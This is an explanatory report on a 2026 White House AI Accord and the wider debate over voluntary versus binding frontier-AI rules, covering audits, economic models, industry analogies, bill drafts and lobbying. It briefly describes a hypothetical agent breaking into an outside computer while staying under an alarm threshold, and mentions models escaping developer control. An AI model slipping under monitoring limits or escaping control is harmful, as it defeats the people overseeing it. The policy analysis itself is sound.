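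The auditor assesses only whether controls are "operating as intended", and a control can work as intended but still be too weak. A company might set an alarm to go off when an agent contacts more than 100 outside computers. If an agent contacted three and broke into one of them, the alarm would not go off, and an auditor who kept to the Accord's wording could report no fault.

Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI and company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The main companies that did not sign are the Chinese developers and, in the United States, Microsoft and Amazon.

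The heads of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir also attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Neither company is a frontier developer, so it matters less that they didn't sign. It is unclear whether the companies that didn't sign refused or the White House never asked them.

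Although only six companies signed the Accord, it describes what every company that trains and deploys frontier models should do. Crowell & Moring note that few companies train such models but many more deploy them, and that it is not yet clear whether deployers will adopt the Accord. For example, a bank that builds a service on a signatory's model has not itself made any commitments under the Accord.

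### Promises without penalties

The obvious objection is that nobody can enforce the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding". A Newsweek commentary argued that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI, according to a summary by Newsroom America. A moral obligation may be enough while companies lose little by complying, but critics worry that it won't be when keeping a promise means losing customers to a rival.

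Trump replies that companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent failures, because their reputations and businesses are at stake. This is true of failures that outsiders can see and trace to a company, but less true of a weak control that hasn't yet caused an accident, especially if only the board reads the auditor's report.

Commercial incentives can also be too weak to prevent harm on a large enough scale. If a company worth $1 trillion has a model that could cause $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders can lose at most their $1 trillion. Even if the company calculates its own interests perfectly, it will spend less on prevention than the danger to everyone else justifies.

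Customers and investors could strengthen the incentive by asking for proof. A hospital group could refuse to buy a model until it has seen the auditor's report, and an insurer could charge more if there is no report. Shareholders could question directors on the board committee, who would find it hard to claim that nobody had told them of a problem. Crowell & Moring connect the Accord's board committee to a broader trend. In 2025, an advisory committee recommended that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, require companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI. This pressure works better if companies share their audit results, but the Accord leaves that decision to them.

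Trump also argued that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI", and said those agencies would pursue criminals who misuse AI. But failing to hire an auditor is not a crime, so his argument doesn't address companies that don't hire one. He suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the industry. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group led by four senior officials, including the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Its announced tasks are to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities. They don't include penalising companies that break the Accord.

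The signatories say in the Accord that they will carry out the controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies". If they would have done so anyway, the lack of penalties does little harm, but the Accord also changes little. Many developers already have internal safety teams, as Crowell & Moring note. For them, the outside auditor and the board committee are more likely to be new, and these are the ones that could find fault with the company's own engineers.

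The last reply is that the promises may become law. The Accord allows for this "over time", although it doesn't support immediate legislation. A company that expects a law may comply early to influence its content or to show that no law is needed. Economists call the prospect of such a law a *regulatory threat*, which works only if companies believe it. Trump weakened the threat on the day of the signing by promising that the government wouldn't limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". Some threat remains, because states are passing their own laws and Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that contains many of the Accord's principles.

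The lack of a law may also cause a problem for the signatories. They have promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A company might hesitate to discuss a strict common standard with its rivals, even if it wanted one.

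### The deadlines agreed in December

On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The White House then announced dates for parts of the Accord. Reuters quoted the White House statement in reports carried by CNA (2026) and The Jerusalem Post (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

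| Date | What the companies are to do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | Whether the company says who leads it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company names the auditor and describes its task |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | The announcement itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | The standards, if the company publishes them |
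| 31 January 2027 | Have a board committee meet to review compliance | Whether the company reports the meeting and its result |

The companies "committed" to minimum standards by the end of January, but said only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. In the statement, the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", which is broader than checking whether controls operate as intended. If the contracts follow the December wording, an auditor could report controls that are too weak as well as those that have broken down.

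The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have no agreed standard to audit against. Starting first could be useful if the companies let the auditors help write the standards. The word "internal" also suggests that each of the six companies may write its own standards rather than share one set, in which case a company could meet the deadline with a very low standard.

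As of 4 December, none of the deadlines had passed, so observers could see which companies had joined and how much the text required of them, but not whether they were complying. By the end of December, it will be clear whether each company has made the announcement it promised and can name an auditor. It will take longer to learn whether the auditors get access to unreleased models and whether a company delays a release because of what they find, and this information may never become public.

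The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days from its announcement to write its report, so the report is due around 1 February 2027, the day after the last of these deadlines. Unless the companies finish early and share their results, the officials will have to write it before they can know much about how well the Accord works.

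## The case that promises need a law behind them

Some people think voluntary promises work largely because of legislation. On this view, companies join and comply when they expect something worse if they don't, so a government that wants better promises should pass a law or make one more likely. Many supporters of the White House Accord instead see voluntary promises as an alternative to legislation.

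The prospect of a law gives companies a reason to offer milder voluntary commitments in its place. Once the law exists, it can penalize companies for breaking their promises, for example by fining a company that ignores its own safety framework.

### What a company will pay to avoid a law

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled this bargain between a polluter and a regulator. If the company accepts a voluntary agreement, it pays for what it has promised. If it refuses, the legislature may or may not impose a mandate. The company therefore accepts if

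cost of the promise ≤ cost of the mandate × chance of the mandate.

Suppose a mandate would cost a company 50 and has a 40% chance of passing. Refusing then costs the company 20 on average, so it will accept promises that cost up to 20. If the chance falls to 10%, it will accept only promises that cost up to 5.

The government also compares the agreement with what it could expect without one. Suppose the mandate would prevent harm worth 80. A company that chooses its own methods may prevent the same harm for less, say 0.5 per unit of harm instead of the mandate's 0.625.

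| Chance of a mandate | Most the company will pay | Harm prevented for that price | Harm the government expects to prevent without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 40% | 20 | 40 | 32 |
| 80% | 40 | 80 | 64 |

With a 40% chance of a mandate, both sides gain from any agreement that prevents harm worth between 32 and 40. Where they settle depends on who bargains better. The agreement prevents at most half as much harm as the mandate would, but the government gets that benefit for certain. In this example, an agreement can prevent as much harm as the mandate only if the chance of a mandate is at least 80%.

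Segerson and Miceli (1997) reached the same general conclusions in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*. When the government deals with a single company, an agreement that benefits both always exists, and it is generally stricter when a law is more likely. With several companies, free-riding can prevent an agreement, because a company that stays out also escapes the law if the others do enough to satisfy the government.

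A government that rules out legislation can therefore ask less of companies. President Trump's promise not to limit AI development, for example, gave companies less to lose by refusing to sign the Accord. If the chance of a law were zero, a company in the model would promise only what it wanted to do anyway.

The threat of state laws can partly replace the threat of a federal one. If there were no chance of a federal law but an even chance of state laws that would cost a company 30, the company would still accept promises that cost up to 15. If Congress then blocked state laws without replacing them, that figure would fall to zero. In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

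The threat can come from executive action as well as from a statute. In June 2026, the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's most advanced models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* calls this a de facto licensing scheme. But such power strengthens a promise only if keeping it protects the company. Signing offers little protection if officials might suspend a careful company's model too.

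The model also assumes that the company keeps its promise. A real company may sign mainly to make a law less likely. If a pledge that costs 5 cuts the chance of the 50-unit mandate from 40% to 20%, the company avoids an expected cost of 10. It does even better if it signs and then does nothing, as long as legislators don't notice.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's experience suggests that outside pressure can persuade companies to join a scheme without making them comply. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In polls, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

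The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but no emission targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much. Companies assessed their own progress. A decade later, the association had not expelled any of them for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a government database to which American factories must report their emissions. Their sample covered 1987 to 1996 and included 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

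King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for more than a pound of a mild solvent. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry. A facility that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty, even if a larger plant emitted more in total.

Companies that polluted more than was typical for their branch of the industry were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to the rest of the industry. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, and improvement sped up after the programme began, but members improved no faster than they had before.

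One explanation is that membership protected companies from criticism. A company could point to the programme after an accident, while outsiders had trouble telling which members had made an effort. King and Lenox suggest that activists and regulators may have turned their attention to non-members, who then improved faster.

These results also show a limit to the threat of regulation. If the public blames a whole industry, a company that does nothing is as well protected against a new law as one that spends heavily. The threat can change a company's behaviour only if it depends on what that company does.

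The association later tightened the programme. By 2002, it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective schemes rely on impartial checks and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

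### Why members are hard to compare with outsiders

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary scheme, so members may have differed from outsiders before it began, a problem called *selection bias*. Suppose ten companies already plan to cut pollution by 30% and ten others plan to cut it by 10%. If the first ten join a scheme that has no effect, members will still cut pollution by 20 percentage points more than outsiders.

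The bias can also make a scheme look worse than it is. Responsible Care's members may have reported their emissions more accurately than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier. Or they may already have made the easy reductions.

To account for lasting differences of this kind, King and Lenox also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. The negative effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. But this method relies only on companies whose membership changed, and most members had belonged from the start. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme slowed its members down, and more confident that it hadn't sped them up.

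The government's 33/50 programme raises a similar problem. In 1991, the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. It measured the cuts from 1988, so reductions companies made before the programme existed counted towards the goal. Two of the chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and the law required producers to phase them out. Total releases could therefore fall a long way even if the promises had no effect, and economists disagree about how much the programme contributed.

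Vidovic and Khanna (2011) combined records of which facilities took part with the emissions that the law required them to report. They avoided voluntary reports because Kim and Lyon had found that companies' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas cuts were biased and might be just greenwash.

The wider research is only mildly encouraging. According to Coglianese and Nash's *Motivating Without Mandates*, when studies detect an effect from voluntary programmes, it is usually small, and the most effective programmes seem to depend on community pressure and regulatory threats. But governments often use such programmes where the threat of regulation is weak. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work* explains that most cover pollutants that the government doesn't yet regulate and for which legal authority may be hard to obtain. Segerson and Miceli's model predicts weak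 promises in those cases.

### Nuclear operators and their regulator

Nuclear power is the best-known case of self-regulation with a strong regulator behind it. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspection teams include staff from other operators. The industry's mutual insurer requires operators to belong to INPO and considers its ratings when setting premiums, so a poor inspection can raise an operator's premiums.

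INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the commission its assessment of a member. The commission could then carry out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

Joseph Rees concluded in a detailed 1994 study that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He described the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". He also noted that INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, and that regulation reduced competition among INPO's members. A utility that shut a reactor for repairs was unlikely to lose customers to a careless rival.

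It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO. The commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and every operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The case shows that peer review can work alongside a powerful regulator, but not that it would have worked without one.

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies. As in the chemical industry, one company's accident can damage the reputation of all. After the agent incidents of summer 2026, careful developers had reason to worry about careless ones.

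Other conditions are missing. AI developers compete fiercely, so a company that delays a model may lose customers. No federal agency inspects and licenses their models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does reactors. AI also has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, with a common measure dating from before companies made their promises. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, which currently include frontier AI.

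Time may matter even more. A legislature can give a voluntary pollution scheme five years and pass a law if it fails. An AI company may release many generations of models in that time, and one serious failure could do irreversible damage. A distant law also does little to deter a company that expects the next two years to decide its place in the market.

### Who wants a law for AI

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024, especially the promise to halt models that pose extreme risks. But he said the commitments "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said in the same announcement that the promises helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

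Both saw the promises as a step towards law, but the British government was less clear. When Computer Weekly asked the government, for its article *AI Seoul Summit*, when it would push for mandatory commitments, a spokesperson said that the agreements "speak for themselves". That answer gave companies little reason to expect that breaking their promises would soon lead to a law.

By June 2026, two of the leading developers were calling for binding federal rules. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments" and that elected governments should make the rules. It proposed seven minimum duties for frontier developers:

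- test models for severe risks and apply safeguards;
- publish safety frameworks and reports;
- hire an independent auditor every year (for large developers);
- report critical safety incidents;
- protect the weights of unreleased models;
- protect whistleblowers;
- face enforceable consequences for breaking the rules.

OpenAI also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. The government would no longer need a company's permission to examine such a model. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response, but it could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline.

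This proposal would therefore make inspection compulsory but leave the decision with the company. If CAISI found a serious danger, the main pressure on the developer would come from publicity and from legal liability for any harm. That is stronger pressure than under the Accord, where the auditor's findings go to the company's board.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published the same month, focuses on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems and automated research. It would require developers to publish and follow a safety framework, issue a risk report every six months and report critical incidents within 15 days. Fines for failing to test models, publish a safety framework or report incidents would rise with a company's global revenue.

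Each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator within six months after the law is enacted. The evaluator would see the full risk report, test the most capable models and publish any disagreement with the company's conclusions. The framework suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random to stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators.

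Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic said there should ultimately be a way to block or deter dangerous models. It offered several options without recommending one. For example, a government agency might act if an evaluator lacked enough access or found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could require the agency to go through a court and bar it from acting on its own risk assessment alone.

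### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said it represented the June framework, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). But the draft is weaker than the options in the framework on several points.

| | OpenAI's June proposal | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's October draft |
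|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside examination** | CAISI before release, plus assessors that it certifies | Independent evaluators, perhaps with licences | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| **Power to stop a model** | None for CAISI | Several options, including a ban on new releases | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| **State laws on the same risks** | Federal law replaces them | Federal law replaces them only if it is rigorous | Federal law replaces rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

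According to Reuters, the draft would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The government might be unable to block a model likely to cause a series of $200 million cyberattacks, depending on whether a court added the damage together.

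Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. A court deciding whether to block a model wouldn't have to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

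The draft also bars other federal agencies from suspending a model. Anthropic had a particular reason to worry about that power, because the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Limits on arbitrary action could make companies more willing to accept a law. But if the limits make a penalty almost impossible to impose, the law gives companies little reason to comply. If keeping a promise costs 20 and breaking it can lead to a penalty of 50, a company that thinks only of money will keep the promise only if it expects breaking it to be penalized at least 40% of the time.

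Hashim also objected to the weak rules for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Bullock still called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, Reuters reported. He considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the rival bill in Congress, while Hashim thought it better than that bill on company security and the risks of automated AI research.

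Anthropic responded that its bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early, private draft.

### Why large companies might want rules

Some people suspect that leading companies ask for regulation to burden smaller rivals, which can less easily afford fixed costs such as audits.

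Anthropic's framework largely avoids this problem by exempting smaller companies. Its duties apply only to developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and are also large, with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. In its proposal, OpenAI gives no such figures but says the rules should focus on the greatest risks and avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups.

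The exemption could let a small developer build a dangerous model without having to follow the rules. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may take less computing to train in future, and suggests that the law might eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do. Until then, a lower computing threshold would reduce the risk but increase the burden on new competitors.

There is more evidence for a different kind of regulatory capture, in which large companies accept mild rules to avoid strict ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared several state bills and found that the strictest had failed, while more modest ones that reflected existing industry practice had become law. The laws that passed therefore probably required less change from the leading developers. This doesn't prove that companies defeated the stricter bills, since legislators may have had their own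 objections.

Federal rules can also save a company money. Suppose a company expects a 60% chance of strict state laws that would cost it $30 million, for an expected cost of $18 million. It would prefer a federal law that overrides them and costs $10 million. The company could sincerely support that law even if it protected the public less than the state laws would have.

A company that proposes a law out of self-interest can still be right. For example, a law that makes all DNA companies screen their orders benefits both the public and the companies that already screen. To judge an AI company's proposal, legislators can ask which duties would force that company to change its behaviour, who could enforce those duties, and which stricter rules the proposal would prevent.

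## The case for binding companies whether or not they agree

When OpenAI and Anthropic called for laws in 2026, they also proposed what those laws should require. Other critics of voluntary schemes think governments shouldn't need companies' agreement, and want laws that bind even developers that objected from the start.

### What is wrong with asking for consent

A company that intends to keep its promises will sign a voluntary agreement only if it gains more from signing than it spends on complying. Suppose that signing earns a company goodwill worth 5. A careful developer already does most of what the agreement requires, so complying would cost it only 2 more, and it signs. A careless developer would have to spend 20, so it refuses, and the agreement covers only the developer that needed it least.

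A company that signs can also weaken its own safety framework later. To weaken a law, it would have to persuade a legislature.

The people exposed to the risk have no say. If a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, many of the victims may never have used the product. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The comparison understates the problem, because the companies are risking other people's lives as well as their own.

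In a purely voluntary scheme, elected officials can't insist on anything, and the public can't vote on the result. This weakens the defense that those officials negotiate for the public.

### Rating voluntary commitments against other regimes

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, April 2026) compares voluntary commitments with five other arrangements, using standards from political theory. The commitments include the White House and Seoul promises and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper rates each of the six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions. The table gives the ratings for four of them. The "UK institute" is Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models that companies agree to share. The FDA is the American agency that regulates medical devices, including those that use AI.

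| Dimension | What it requires | Voluntary commitments | UK institute | EU AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Public reasons that the people affected could accept | Failing | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability | An outside body that can see what a company does, demand explanations and impose consequences | Failing | Adequate | Strained | Strong |
| Corrigibility | Effective ways to correct or stop an AI system | Strained | Failing | Adequate | Strong |
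| Non-domination | Affected people can challenge decisions | Failing | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity | Decisions at the lowest level that can make them well | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| Institutional resilience | Backups, so that one failure doesn't disable the whole arrangement | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |

The other two arrangements were sentencing software in American courts and international nuclear inspections, which Rost included as a possible model for AI. Neither failed on any dimension, while voluntary commitments failed on four, mainly because no one outside the company has authority over it. The company defines the danger, runs the tests, interprets the results and decides what to do. Rost calls this "self-referential opacity" and argues that publishing more information can't fix it, since no outside body has the power to act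 on it. In 2024, for example, when OpenAI dissolved the team that studied how to control AI more capable than people and senior safety researchers left, no outside body could require the company to justify this.

The ratings are Rost's own judgement. No second analyst checked them, and Rost presents the patterns as hypotheses. The "strained" rating that voluntary commitments get for corrigibility looks lenient. Rost gives it because companies can correct their own models, but rates the UK institute as "failing" because it can't block a release. Rost concedes that a reviewer could rate both as failing.

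The legitimacy rating, by contrast, follows almost directly from Rost's definitions. An arrangement fails on legitimacy if private companies use something like government authority without democratic authorisation. A scheme run by companies would therefore fail even if it prevented every accident. Rost's comparison supports the complaint that the public has no control over voluntary schemes, but it doesn't measure whether binding rules prevent more harm.

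The FDA's high ratings come from powers that no voluntary scheme has. The agency can order a recall or withdraw permission to sell a device. It also has a partial answer to the objection that laws can't keep up with software. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes to its device and, once the agency accepts it, make those changes without a new application. Changes beyond the plan trigger another review. Rost suggests a similar system for frontier models. However, the FDA had not authorised any device based on generative AI, so its method was untested on such systems.

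A law doesn't guarantee good ratings. The EU AI Act was rated as strained on three dimensions, partly because it relies heavily on companies to assess themselves.

### How companies influence the rules

Critics who want binding rules also worry about regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), say capture occurs when industry influence causes a policy to go against the public interest. Lobbying for a good rule is therefore not capture, and neither is a bad rule that officials wrote without industry influence.

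Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, but none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. In 15 of 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems and solutions officials consider, as an important channel of influence. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in 10 and control of information in 9.

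Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Those who worried about the future mostly feared weak rules or none. The R Street Institute points to the opposite danger, that large companies use strict rules to raise their rivals' costs, but only three interviews dealt with effects on competition. The interview study was a small, early survey of expert opinion, and companies have since become much more active in politics.

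Developers can choose which facts about their unreleased models to share with officials. Independent advice is hard to find because industry money also reaches universities. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. Such ties don't make their advice wrong, but a government that consults ten experts may hear fewer than ten independent views.

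Some former government officials and aides have moved to AI companies. A former top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. In France, the former official Cédric O co-founded Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the AI Act that would have helped the company. The experts disagreed about how much such moves mattered in 2024, but some expected more of them once AI laws took effect and companies needed people who understood the laws.

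The clearest documented case is the drafting of the EU Code, in which almost 400 organisations took part. *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, found that model developers had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting. The other 350 or so organisations attended larger meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance and couldn't unmute themselves. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and heard there that only minor changes were still possible.

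In one case, the investigators could compare a lobbying demand with the result. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that companies shouldn't have to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as one of the main risks. In the third draft, the drafters moved it to a list of risks for "potential consideration". This doesn't prove that lobbying caused the change, since they may have had their own reasons.

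Both groups behind the investigation campaign against corporate lobbying. Google, by contrast, complained to the European Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. The Commission says its AI Office gave all participants access to information and a chance to contribute. But members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act also objected that early drafts of the Code weakened the Act, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

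The investigation also found that consultants who helped the AI Office with the process had business ties to model developers. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that campaigners prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman. A professor of public management told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

The Code's drafting also supports the objection to consent, because companies could bargain by threatening not to sign. One civil society participant said that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, so officials wanted to give them "enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati made a similar criticism in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), shortly before the Code was published. They noted that Meta had announced its refusal months before the text was final, and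 that the Commission could adopt the Code without any signatures.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that, before the 2026 midterm elections, AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, as long as it doesn't give the money to candidates.

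The largest network, Leading the Future, favours a single national approach to AI regulation. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Public First Action supports candidates who want more government oversight. It had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

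The biggest contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI safety bill, was running. A committee in the Leading the Future network spent $8.3 million against him, and a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million for him. He lost 39% to 35%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which relayed a count by CNBC. Across all federal races up to 20 October, Leading the Future spent about $34 million, and groups that wanted stronger safeguards spent about $39 million.

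Most of the candidates whom Leading the Future supported in competitive races lost in November, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, so these figures don't show companies buying a Congress opposed to regulation. But the spending may still deter legislators from proposing rules, an effect that election results wouldn't show. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said that the network had tried to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding the subject.

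Voters may also have trouble telling what the money is for. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad said a Utah Democrat had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

Binding rules don't prevent capture, because companies lobby over laws too. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) concluded that large technology companies had largely kept much-needed requirements for general-purpose models out of the AI Act. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that companies often promote their own practices as the standard, knowing that rivals with fewer resources will struggle to meet it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a central regulator could face pressure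 from other groups, such as lawyers and media companies whose income AI threatens.

A captured law can do more damage than a captured promise, since every company has to follow the law. But legislators vote on laws in public, and voters can replace those legislators. A company can write or weaken its own promise without either check.

### Do pledges delay laws?

Some critics believe companies make promises partly to delay legislation. A pledge can make a problem look solved, or give legislators a reason to wait to see whether it works. It can also influence the law that eventually follows. One expert told Wei and colleagues that announcements such as the White House commitments "essentially" set the agenda for regulation.

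The timing is consistent with the charge that voluntary pledges hold back legislation, but doesn't prove it. More than three years after the first White House commitments, Congress had not agreed on rules for frontier models. Britain, which helped organise the Seoul commitments, had not passed its proposed frontier AI bill by early 2026. But both legislatures might have failed to act even without the pledges. California passed its law after companies had made their promises, and the law requires a safety document much like the one they had promised in Seoul, so the pledge may have made legislation easier there.

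The EU came closer to directly replacing binding rules with voluntary ones. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, negotiators weakened most of the AI Act's binding duties for general-purpose models in December 2023 and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. But companies still have to obey the rest of the Act.

Better evidence would show what legislators would have done without the pledge. It could come from company emails that describe a pledge as a way to stop a particular bill, or from a sponsor who postpones a bill and gives the pledge as the reason. Researchers could also compare states that considered similar bills at different times. If support fell only in the states that voted after a pledge, the charge would be more convincing, provided nothing else had changed.

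The White House Accord will test whether voluntary commitments delay legislation or help it along. Members of Congress were circulating several AI bills in late 2026, some with bipartisan support, so the Accord had not stopped legislative work. If sponsors put their bills aside in 2027 to see how the companies' auditors perform, that would be evidence of delay. If they turn the promise to hire an auditor into a legal duty, the Accord will have helped.

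### From compulsory audits to a ban

Supporters of binding rules disagree about what the rules should require. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued for legislation in general terms after questioning Nvidia's Jensen Huang at a hearing in December 2026. She said his actions showed why "he cannot be trusted" and why Congress had to pass laws, the Associated Press reported.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Companies could keep building more capable models, but outsiders would inspect their work. The audits depend on auditors understanding the models, and the institute's policy director, Nat Purser, said oversight was becoming harder as models grew more powerful.

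The campaign group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, said a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. A halt would require less technical judgement than an audit, although officials would still have to define frontier development and detect violations. It would delay useful models as well as dangerous ones. In a CNBC poll, 52% of registered voters said companies should pause advanced AI development until Congress passes rules, and 32% wanted development to continue.

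Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. It could last longer than Irreplaceable's pause but cover less, since companies might still develop AI below the prohibited level. Someone would have to set that level, and developers would have an interest in where it was set.

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but President Trump can veto bills and opposes measures that could slow the AI industry. Members of each party also disagree among themselves about whether a federal law should replace state laws.

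### What a law can't do alone

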